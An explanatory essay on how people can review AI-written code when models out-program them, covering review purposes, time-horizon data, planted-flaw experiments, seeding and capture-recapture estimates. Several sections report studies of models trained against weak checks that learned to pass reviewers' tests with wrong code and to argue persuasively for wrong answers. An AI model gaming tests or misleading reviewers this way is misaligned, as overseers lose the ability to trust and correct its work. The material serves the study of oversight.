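# Reviewing AI-written code when models outpace human experts in software but not in other fields

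## Code review when the author is more skilled than the reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Most professional software teams require it. The practice developed among programmers of roughly similar skill, and when their skills differed, the stronger programmer was often the reviewer. AI models now write most of the code at some companies, and their skill has risen quickly. If a model becomes a better programmer than anyone on the team, a weaker programmer will have to judge whether its code contains mistakes.

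### One change from request to release

Suppose a company's payroll office wants overtime on public holidays to pay double. An author, either a developer or an AI model, edits the function that calculates pay. Developers call a proposed edit like this a change, or a pull request. The reviewer sees it as a diff, which lists the lines the author removed and added, with a little of the surrounding code. Here the author removed one line and added four.

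Automated tests run before the reviewer looks at the code. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with an expected answer. For example, eight hours of holiday overtime, paid at double a $20 hourly wage, should come to $320. Testers call whatever determines the right answer the test oracle, and here it is a number the author typed in. If the author misunderstood the overtime rules, the code and the number will be wrong in the same way and the test will pass.

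It passes, and the reviewer reads the diff. She asks about a night shift that starts on the holiday and ends the next morning. The new code pays double for the whole shift. Whether that is a defect depends on the company's overtime agreement, which neither she nor the author has read. The payroll office checks the agreement and finds that only the hours before midnight count as holiday hours. The author corrects the code and adds a test for night shifts, the reviewer approves, and the author merges the change into the shared codebase. The payroll office gets it with the next release.

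To catch this, the reviewer had to think of night shifts and somebody had to know the agreement, but the reviewer didn't need great programming skill. The specification, which states what the software must do, had no rule for midnight.

### What review is for

Most people think of code review first as a way to find defects. Teams also use it to keep code maintainable, spread knowledge of the codebase, and make someone answerable for each change. Some of these purposes depend on the reviewer's skill much more than others.

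Of the purposes of code review, finding defects depends most on the reviewer's skill. A fresh reader can catch slips that a better programmer overlooked, and she may know things about the setting where the software is used, such as how night shifts work, that the author does not. But a skilled author has usually removed the easy faults before review, so the remaining ones are those that a skilled programmer found hard to see. A less skilled reviewer is unlikely to find them unless she has other knowledge or tools to help.

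A less skilled reviewer is in one way the better judge of whether code is maintainable, meaning that whoever edits the program next can follow it. If she cannot follow the change, the next person on the team probably cannot either. Her confusion counts for less if only models will ever edit that code. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Anthropic's staff did not fully agree on how well Claude met the second requirement, but many thought its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

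Spreading knowledge asks for no special skill at all, since people learn by reading work better than their own. It does ask for time.

Making someone answerable for code is partly a legal and organizational matter. If a change to a payroll program leaves four hundred people underpaid, someone has to explain why it was approved. That person can be a weaker programmer than the author, much as a hospital director answers for surgeons. But a reviewer who cannot judge the code needs test results or other evidence she can judge. Otherwise she has no grounds for approving the change, and her signature only determines who is blamed.

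### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a reviewer does the first job. Suppose she reads 200 changes, of which 160 are correct and the other 40 contain a total of 50 defects. She reports 45 defects, and 36 of them are real.

| Measure | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of real defects that the reviewer finds | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Precision: share of reported defects that are real | 36 of 45 | 80% |
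| False acceptance rate: share of wrong changes that the reviewer approves | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| False alarm rate: share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects | 8 of 160 | 5% |

In real code nobody knows the true number of defects, which makes recall and the false acceptance rate hard to measure.

When the author improves, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are also mistaken, even if she reads as well as before. Suppose a better author writes the next 200 changes and gets only 4 wrong. If the reviewer's rates stay the same, she approves 1 of the wrong changes and rejects 3, and she also rejects about 10 of the 196 correct ones. About three in four of her rejections are now mistaken, up from about one in five, and her colleagues might understandably start to ignore her. Her rates would probably change too, because the few mistakes a better author makes are likely to be harder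 to catch.

### Why software may come first

Models are likely to pass human experts early in software because computers can check much of the work and training data is plentiful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Code suits this method because tests can grade thousands of attempts with no person involved. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Wei's "verifier's rule", which holds that the ease of training a model to do a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to check. Public repositories also hold decades of programs, along with the edits that repaired them and often discussion of those edits.

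The first feature has a drawback, because training of this kind improves whatever the scoring program measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. So a model may be far ahead of people at writing code that passes tests, but less far ahead, or behind, at producing the change the payroll office wanted.

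METR has also compared fields, rating each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success equal β × log₂(h/t), where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software and research tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6. At that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes still fails about one in five tasks that take a person 20 minutes.

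METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and made a separate calculation for Tesla's self-driving software. Software shared the lead with contest mathematics and science questions, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer through its screen or a web page, though they grew about as fast. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled in about 20 months.

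METR called each benchmark's result fairly noisy and pointed out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, which makes them easy to train on. It also noted that the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about most of the fields where we might hope people remain the better judges. The size of the gap can also mislead, because a factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, which take about two years at four months each. METR had data on too few of the slower fields to tell whether they would catch up or stall.

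A January 2026 note by one of the original study's main authors repeated some of the same cautions. METR still saw horizons differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world, for example, was only about two minutes. The note also warned against reading the software numbers too closely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. And some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, as in much of the code that teams review most carefully.

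By May 2026, METR described time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its existing tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. A long horizon does not by itself mean that a model is a better programmer than the best reviewers. The people METR timed were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were unfamiliar with each project. They were also writing code, which is a different task from reviewing it.

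Newer comparisons between fields are patchier. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer software, found in June that agents struggled with 44.4% of the tasks that people rated easy, largely because of difficulty with seeing and clicking. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results for public models. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical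 arguments. This is the most direct recent evidence that people keep an edge in some kinds of judgment, but it rests on tasks close to AI research, and there is still little evidence about fields such as accounting, nursing and payroll.

### How much there is to read

Reviewers also have to keep up with more code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

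Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to the amended filing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), average daily code per engineer in the three months to 30 September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

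The eightfold and 45-fold figures can't be compared directly, and neither can the 80% and 90% shares. The May share counts lines merged to production, and Anthropic noted then that its leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. Montoro points out that the company's filing did not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. The eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, while the 45-fold figure is an average that a few very heavy users of AI could pull up. Growth since 2024 is very large by either measure.

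Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that AI had raised output about fourfold, and the company suspected the truth was somewhat lower. But the amount of code to review still grows with the line count, because a reviewer has to read each line whether or not it was worth writing. If reading one colleague's output took an hour a day in 2024, at the same pace it would take eight hours a day at the spring 2026 volume and more than 24 at the autumn volume.

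Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, writing it eight times faster cuts the total from five hours to one and a half, and even instant writing would still leave the hour of review.

A better author also reduces the number of wrong changes that reach users by less if it produces more changes. The reviewer in the table let 10 wrong changes through out of 200. Suppose she now reviews an author that goes wrong a tenth as often but produces eight times as many changes. Of these 1,600 changes, 32 are wrong, and at the same false acceptance rate she approves 8 of them, so almost as many wrong changes reach users as before. This assumes she reads eight times as much with the same care.

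Few teams are this far along. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when working on production software for large organizations, and one said an agent usually ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute. But the volume of code is growing outside AI companies too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, handled about one billion commits (saved sets of edits) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic.

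### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. They hope to exploit the fact that checking work is often easier than producing it. The payroll clerk could not have written the overtime function, but she can work out one payslip by hand and compare the results. She can also use tools, split a large question into smaller ones that she can answer, or insist that the author supply evidence in a form she understands. But she may check only the payslips she thinks of, and miss a defect that appears when a night shift, a public holiday and a mid-month pay rise coincide. A stronger author's remaining mistakes are likely to be of that sort. Anthropic still lists the supervision of stronger models by weaker ones as an open problem.

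A software team faces two practical questions. How should it redesign review when even its best human reviewers may miss the errors the author missed, and could not read all the code anyway? And can people who know payroll, medicine or another field where AI is weaker provide checks on software that AI writes better than they could?

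## What people catch when they read code

Developers miss many defects even in short changes that show everything needed to spot them. How many they miss depends on the kind of defect and what they are looking for, so no single recall figure describes human reviewers. The clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers planted security flaws in code. Research on reviewing AI-written code is newer, and much of it measured how reviewers rated or looked at the code instead of whether they found its defects.

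### Planted flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a readiness to flag anything suspicious.

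In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change contained a SQL injection flaw, which textbooks have long warned about, where text that a user types becomes part of a database command and can alter what the command does. For the other 66, the change contained a flaw with no familiar pattern, in which the code accepted a negative number that gave the user an unearned benefit. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in a corner case, an unusual input that the code should handle but doesn't. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

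A second look gives people both a hint and more time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 participants to review a 160-line change with or without an instruction to look for security flaws. The change wrote users' sensitive details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Planted defect | Found without a hint | Found after a hint to look for security flaws |
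|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), over two readings |
| Unchecked negative number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), over two readings |
| Corner-case bug (2021) | 76 of 146 (52%) | nobody else found it |
| Sensitive details in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

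The 2022 paper describes reviewers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share who found the outdated password protection roughly tripled, still a large effect for one sentence of instruction. Some participants also got a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this code change. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, although both covered the planted flaws.

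Many reviewers evidently knew enough to recognize a flaw but were looking for something else. In the 2021 experiment, several people who found the SQL injection on the second reading said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Reviewers seldom do so unprompted. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an older classification in which most changes resulting from reviews concern structure and documentation. A hint also directs reviewers only to the kind of defect it mentions. Nobody who looked again for a vulnerability in the 2021 experiment reported the corner-case bug.

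More than half of the reviewers with security instructions still missed the details in the error log, so attention doesn't explain everything. The one person who caught them without a hint worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. Two security engineers who tried the change before the experiment found both of its flaws. In 2021, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, while years of professional experience made no significant difference. Three people are very little evidence, but their results fit the idea that reviewers find what their own work has taught them to look for.

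The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, with no colleague to ask and nothing at stake. A reviewer who knows the codebase might do better. We can learn little from the experiments about the very best reviewers. Only the corner-case bug resembles the ordinary errors that make up most of a team's defects. The researchers chose it because developers typically check for bugs of that type, but about half of the participants missed it.

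The gap between 65% and 21% may be the most useful result for a team reviewing a very strong author's code. The defects such an author leaves behind are more likely to resemble the unchecked negative number than the textbook SQL injection. If so, 21% is the better first guess at the share of defects a reviewer will catch.

### When a model wrote the code

In an early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) asked 47 participants to write short programs where security mistakes were easy to make. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model. On four of the five tasks analyzed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and Codex is long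 obsolete, so the error rates are now mostly of historical interest. The overconfidence may persist with newer models, since the participants were also the only people checking the assistant's code.

Training can make a model's wrong programs harder to recognize. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people approve of. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they built a substitute. In a pilot, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded a small code model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdict, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

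Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

The training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised the share of programs that were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students wrongly approved 47.9% of programs after training, up from 29.6% before, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

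Wen and colleagues offer several explanations. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even when they failed more of the full test set than the earlier programs did. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so students gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

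When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it got better at the task, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. So the problem was the weak check used in training. Any check is likely to become less useful once the model that wrote the code has been rewarded in training for passing that check or one much like it.

The experiment used a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, puzzle-like problems instead of changes to a real codebase, and only ten students. Nine of the ten became less accurate, but the statistical evidence for programming was borderline (p = 0.049). We don't know whether expert reviewers would have been fooled as often, or whether today's models would have the same effect, since their developers may train them against much better tests.

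### Does it help to know that a model wrote it?

Recent experiments give little support for the idea that reviewers make up some of the difference by reading AI-written code more suspiciously. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI did not detectably change how the engineers rated the code or its author. They rated identical code and its author higher when the author was presented as a principal engineer instead of a junior one.

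The seniority result may matter more for a strong AI author, because if a job title makes code look better, a model's reputation might too. Butler and colleagues did not test that. They measured ratings and numbers of comments, so we can't calculate the share of planted bugs that reviewers caught. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually had to require at least one.

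Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were labelled as AI-generated. People looked longer at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, but they scanned them no more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so the experiment can't show whether looking longer helps.

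In the recent experiment that comes closest to measuring missed errors, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Developers report more caution than these experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Yet in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. About 99% had at least once accepted AI code that later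 turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53), but they may differ from other respondents in other ways too. The two surveys also asked about different situations, and trying out code on one's own machine carries less risk than approving it for everyone.

### Leaked credentials in agents' changes

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to real projects. It used a language model as a judge, along with manual analysis, and found at least one "security smell", a pattern that often signals a weakness, in 38.9% of them. Most of the smells concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that a project relies on. Nearly all the critical ones were credentials, such as passwords or access keys, written directly into the code. Automated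 checks and human reviewers together failed to detect 81.1% of the genuine leaked credentials before the changes were merged.

People working alongside agents had introduced 67.6% of those credentials themselves, so the finding doesn't prove that people can't see a model's mistakes. A password in the code is also easy to spot, and a reviewer who reads the line and knows the rule doesn't need great programming skill to object. More likely, nobody read the line, or whoever did was thinking about something else. Rahman and colleagues cite research on code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

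The 81.1% is therefore a failure rate for the whole process, and it doesn't measure how well an attentive reader would have done. It does suggest that some of the missed defects blamed on strong authors were missed because nobody read the code. A team that merges changes unread will miss defects whoever wrote them, and better reviewers won't help until someone or something looks at every line.

### Why readers miss defects

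Reviewers don't have time to study every line equally, so they use the look of the code to decide where to slow down. This works tolerably well with human authors, because someone who names variables carelessly has often been careless with the logic too. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that the cue fails with language models because they produce probable text, so their code looks plausible even when it is wrong. That account leaves out training against tests, which now shapes much of how models write code. It also doesn't fit the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which became both more convincing and harder to read. Students accepted them because they passed tests. A change can mislead a reviewer by looking tidy, or by being so tangled that she stops reading and trusts the test results.

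Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code, yet reviewers' comments on their pull requests were more often neutral or positive in tone than comments on human ones. The tone doesn't prove that reviewers missed the duplication, but duplicated code is easy to miss because each copy looks fine by itself and the other copy is usually outside the diff. If a payroll program contains the overtime rule twice, someone may eventually correct one copy and leave the other wrong.

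Reviewers also rely on knowing what the author meant. The payroll reviewer could have asked a colleague whether he had thought about night shifts, and taken any hesitation as a warning. When an agent writes the change, the person who submits it may not know the answer. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. The instructions given to the model can provide part of the missing information, and 14 of the 32 people in the eye-tracking study used them, either as a requirement to check against or as background. But instructions include only what the requester thought to mention, and nobody had mentioned midnight in the payroll case.

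She could ask the model to explain its code, but the explanation may mislead her. Wen and colleagues also tested people on questions about long passages of text, with the model arguing for its answer. When the researchers trained the model on a reward that imitated human judgments of such arguments, people's false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and it invented or selected evidence that readers found convincing. Those readers had only three minutes per question, and a programmer can check an explanation against the code. She should still verify the explanation before relying on it.

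Large changes are especially hard to review because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the size of the change. Many defects come from two pieces of code that are each reasonable but don't work together. A change that touches 10 functions has 45 pairs that might conflict, and one that touches 40 has 780. Reviewers don't check every pair, so they have to guess which ones matter. The experiments above mostly used changes of about 80 to 160 lines, and Khojah and colleagues deliberately removed dependencies between files, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers would catch in an agent's work across a dozen files. Splitting such a change into small pieces makes each one easier to read, but a conflict between two pieces may not be visible in either one.

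Tiredness presumably makes all of this worse, though these experiments hardly tested it. The eye-tracking sessions lasted an hour. Perry and colleagues saw no sign of fatigue in sessions of up to two hours, but their participants were writing code, which is less monotonous than approving it. Nobody in these studies spent a whole day reading a fast agent's output. The experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* already saved effort by, for example, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is understandable when there is too much to read, but it leaves the reviewer dependent on whoever wrote the tests.

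Rare defects may be the hardest problem for a team whose coding model keeps improving. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, apparently because they come to expect nothing and stop searching sooner. Code reviewers may well do the same, since a reviewer who has approved fifty good changes in a row has less reason to keep looking than one who finds a problem in every fifth change. Braz and colleagues planted defects in every change in both of their experiments, and participants may have guessed that a study of code review would contain something to find, so even 21% could be too high for a reviewer at work.

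## Measuring whether the models have overtaken the reviewers

The volunteers in those experiments were reading unfamiliar code, so an organization's own reviewers may do better or worse. The organization can test them on its own code, alongside the models it might use. A payroll company, for example, could give a reviewer and a model the same 120 changes, each with one known defect. It should count each kind of defect separately, because a model may be far ahead on one kind and behind on another.

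| Kind of defect (invented counts) | Found by the reviewer | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook security flaw | 26 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Conflict with code in another file | 9 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Payroll rule applied wrongly | 24 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| All | 59 of 120 | 80 of 120 |

The model has the better total, but the company would catch fewer than half as many wrongly applied payroll rules if it replaced its reviewer with the model.

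### Seeding known defects

A company can get such counts by planting, or seeding, known defects, as the researchers did in the security experiments. A tester adds a defect to some real changes, leaves others unaltered and mixes them all into the normal review queue. People and models review the same changes with the same background information. The unaltered changes are needed to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything has perfect recall. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, though not when, and a safeguard must stop a seeded change from reaching users if everyone approves it.

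The company's own past defects make good seeds, and the tester can restore one by undoing its fix. Invented defects are limited to what the tester can think of, which may not include the mistakes a stronger author makes. If the code is public, however, a model may have seen a past defect's fix in training. Private code, or code written after the model's training ended, avoids this problem.

Seeding takes many changes to give a clear answer. A reviewer who finds 24 of 40 seeded defects has a measured recall of 60%, but her true recall could easily be from 45% to 74%. If reviewers look less carefully when defects are rare, the seeds should be rare too. At one seed in every 50 changes, 40 defects of a single kind take 2,000 changes, or four working weeks for a team that reviews 100 a day. Denser seeding is faster but probably overstates how well people review on an ordinary day. The density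 should matter less for a model that starts each review with no memory of earlier changes.

### Replaying past incidents

A company can also test reviewers on changes that caused past incidents, since deliberately planted bugs may not resemble the defects that cause trouble in practice. For each incident, an engineer finds the change that introduced the fault, restores the codebase as it stood just before the merge, and asks a reviewer to read the change. The reviewer should get credit only for identifying the actual cause, not for a vague warning about error handling. The engineer should decide what counts as identifying the cause before reading any of the reviewers' reports.

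Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase. The company replayed past incidents from its chat service, claude.ai, and found that the reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused them before they reached users. It says the engineers who wrote the code are among the best in the world at building such systems. Anthropic did not report how many incidents it replayed or how many harmless changes the reviewer also flagged.

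Anthropic measured how much Claude would have added to the existing review, and a third of the incident-causing bugs is a lot. The result doesn't prove that Claude is a better reviewer than those engineers. Every bug in the replay had already got past the checks in place at the time, so the people who made those checks automatically score zero. The bugs they did catch never caused incidents, so they don't appear in the replay. To compare Claude with engineers, a company would also have to show the old changes to engineers who don't remember the incidents.

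### Reviewing the same changes blind

People and models can also review the same current changes without seeing each other's comments. Someone then puts all the comments into one format, removes any clue to who wrote them, and shuffles them. Judges mark each reported defect as real or not. This procedure can find defects that nobody knew about, but the judges have to investigate every report.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) made a similar comparison, but not a blind one. The researchers took 447 comments by human reviewers on 179 pull requests and asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo to review the same code. The model suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested. It also made 1,189 comments that matched no human one, and the researchers judged about 40% of a sample of these to be meaningful. ChatGPT-4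 Turbo is too old for these results to show how people compare with current models, but the study shows that a reviewer can miss most of what another reviewer reports and still find other real problems.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is tagged.

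Suppose a person finds 12 defects, a model finds 20, and 8 are the same. The model found two thirds of the person's defects. If it also found two thirds of all the defects, its 20 are two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 20 / 8 = 30

The person and the model together found 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 different defects, so about 6 of the estimated 30 remain unfound. The person's estimated recall is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and the model's is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The model found more defects, so its recall is higher whatever the true total is. The estimated total matters for judging how many defects both missed.

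The method assumes that the model is as likely to find a defect the person missed as one the person found. The estimate equals the true number of defects multiplied by the model's recall on all defects and divided by the model's recall on the defects the person found, so it is right only when those two recalls are equal.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the code contains another ten defects that come from misreading the overtime agreement, which neither reviewer has seen. Both reviewers miss all ten, so the estimate stays at 30, but the true total is 40 and 16 defects remain.

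Complementary skills make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 30 defects, 15 in payroll rules and 15 in technical matters. The person finds 9 of the payroll defects and 3 of the technical ones. The model finds 5 of the payroll defects and all 15 technical ones, and the two have 3 of each kind in common. Their totals are again 12 and 20, but the overlap is 6, so the estimate is 12 × 20 / 6 = 40. Calculating each kind separately gives the right answer, 15 and 15. This is another reason to count kinds of defect separately, but doing so doesn't correct for blind spots that both reviewers share.

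In Anthropic's replay, Claude would have missed about two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that shared blind spots are common. If Claude catches more than a third of the bugs that people catch, which seems likely, a capture-recapture estimate of the number of bugs in that codebase would be too low.

*Following Dragons* (2026) provides a real example of overlap from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. It reports that a fuzzer guided by a language model's annotations found 24 bugs, 15 of which human-written annotations had also exposed. By the reasoning above, the human annotations would expose about 63% of all the bugs. That estimate is probably too high, because the model annotated 37 functions that people had selected, so both sets of annotations were likely to miss bugs elsewhere in the code.

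Small counts add more uncertainty. With findings of 12, 20 and 8, the usual formula for sampling error gives a total between 24, which would mean no defects remain to be found, and about 37. A single disputed match changes the estimate by three or four defects, and such disputes are common. Crupi and colleagues initially disagreed on 99 of the 447 cases when judging whether the model had raised the same issue as a person.

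### Vulnerabilities that people missed for years

The largest body of results comes from security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. By late May, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

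*Project Glasswing* (Kearns, 2026) mentions that one of the flaws was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and had gone undetected through five million automated tests.

Models can evidently find many serious flaws that years of human review missed. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) says Mythos Preview can match or surpass elite human experts at finding vulnerabilities. Glasswing's results are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model missed, so we can't calculate its recall, and Anthropic didn't report having experts search the same code for a comparable time. A flaw that went unnoticed for years also wasn't necessarily hard for experts to find, because perhaps nobody had read that part of the code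 closely in that time.

### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

Models looked less impressive when a project's maintainers, who decide what code goes into it, judged their work. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three well-known open-source projects review 296 changes that five AI models had written to fix reported issues. The maintainers were not told who had written each change. They accepted only about a third to a half of the changes in the main analysis, all of which had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

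METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they rejected 32%. After adjusting for this rejection rate, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers' decisions than based on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

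Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after review. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines, and maintainers may have recognized some of the human ones. Much stronger models have appeared since. The study compared AI-written changes with human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether an AI reviewer would have raised the same objections as the maintainers. It does show that people who knew the projects noticed many problems the tests missed.

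*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers set tasks from projects they maintain and listed in advance the objections that would make them refuse a change. A computer can check some of these criteria by running the code, and a language model judges others, such as readability, against the maintainers' written standards. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

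In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The maintainer's criteria ruled this out because a later edit to the function could separate the lines. No test of the program's current behavior could show that the maintainer was right, because the user would see the same text either way.

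### Who decides that a reported defect is real?

Except for defects known in advance, every count above depends on someone deciding which reports are correct, usually the best expert available. If a model is better than the expert, it will report some real defects that she doesn't recognize. Suppose it reports 50 defects, of which 45 are real, but she recognizes only 36 of those. She will put its precision at 72% when it is really 90%. She may also accept a persuasive report of a defect that doesn't exist. These mistakes alone could lead an organization to conclude that its people are still ahead of the models, or well behind them.

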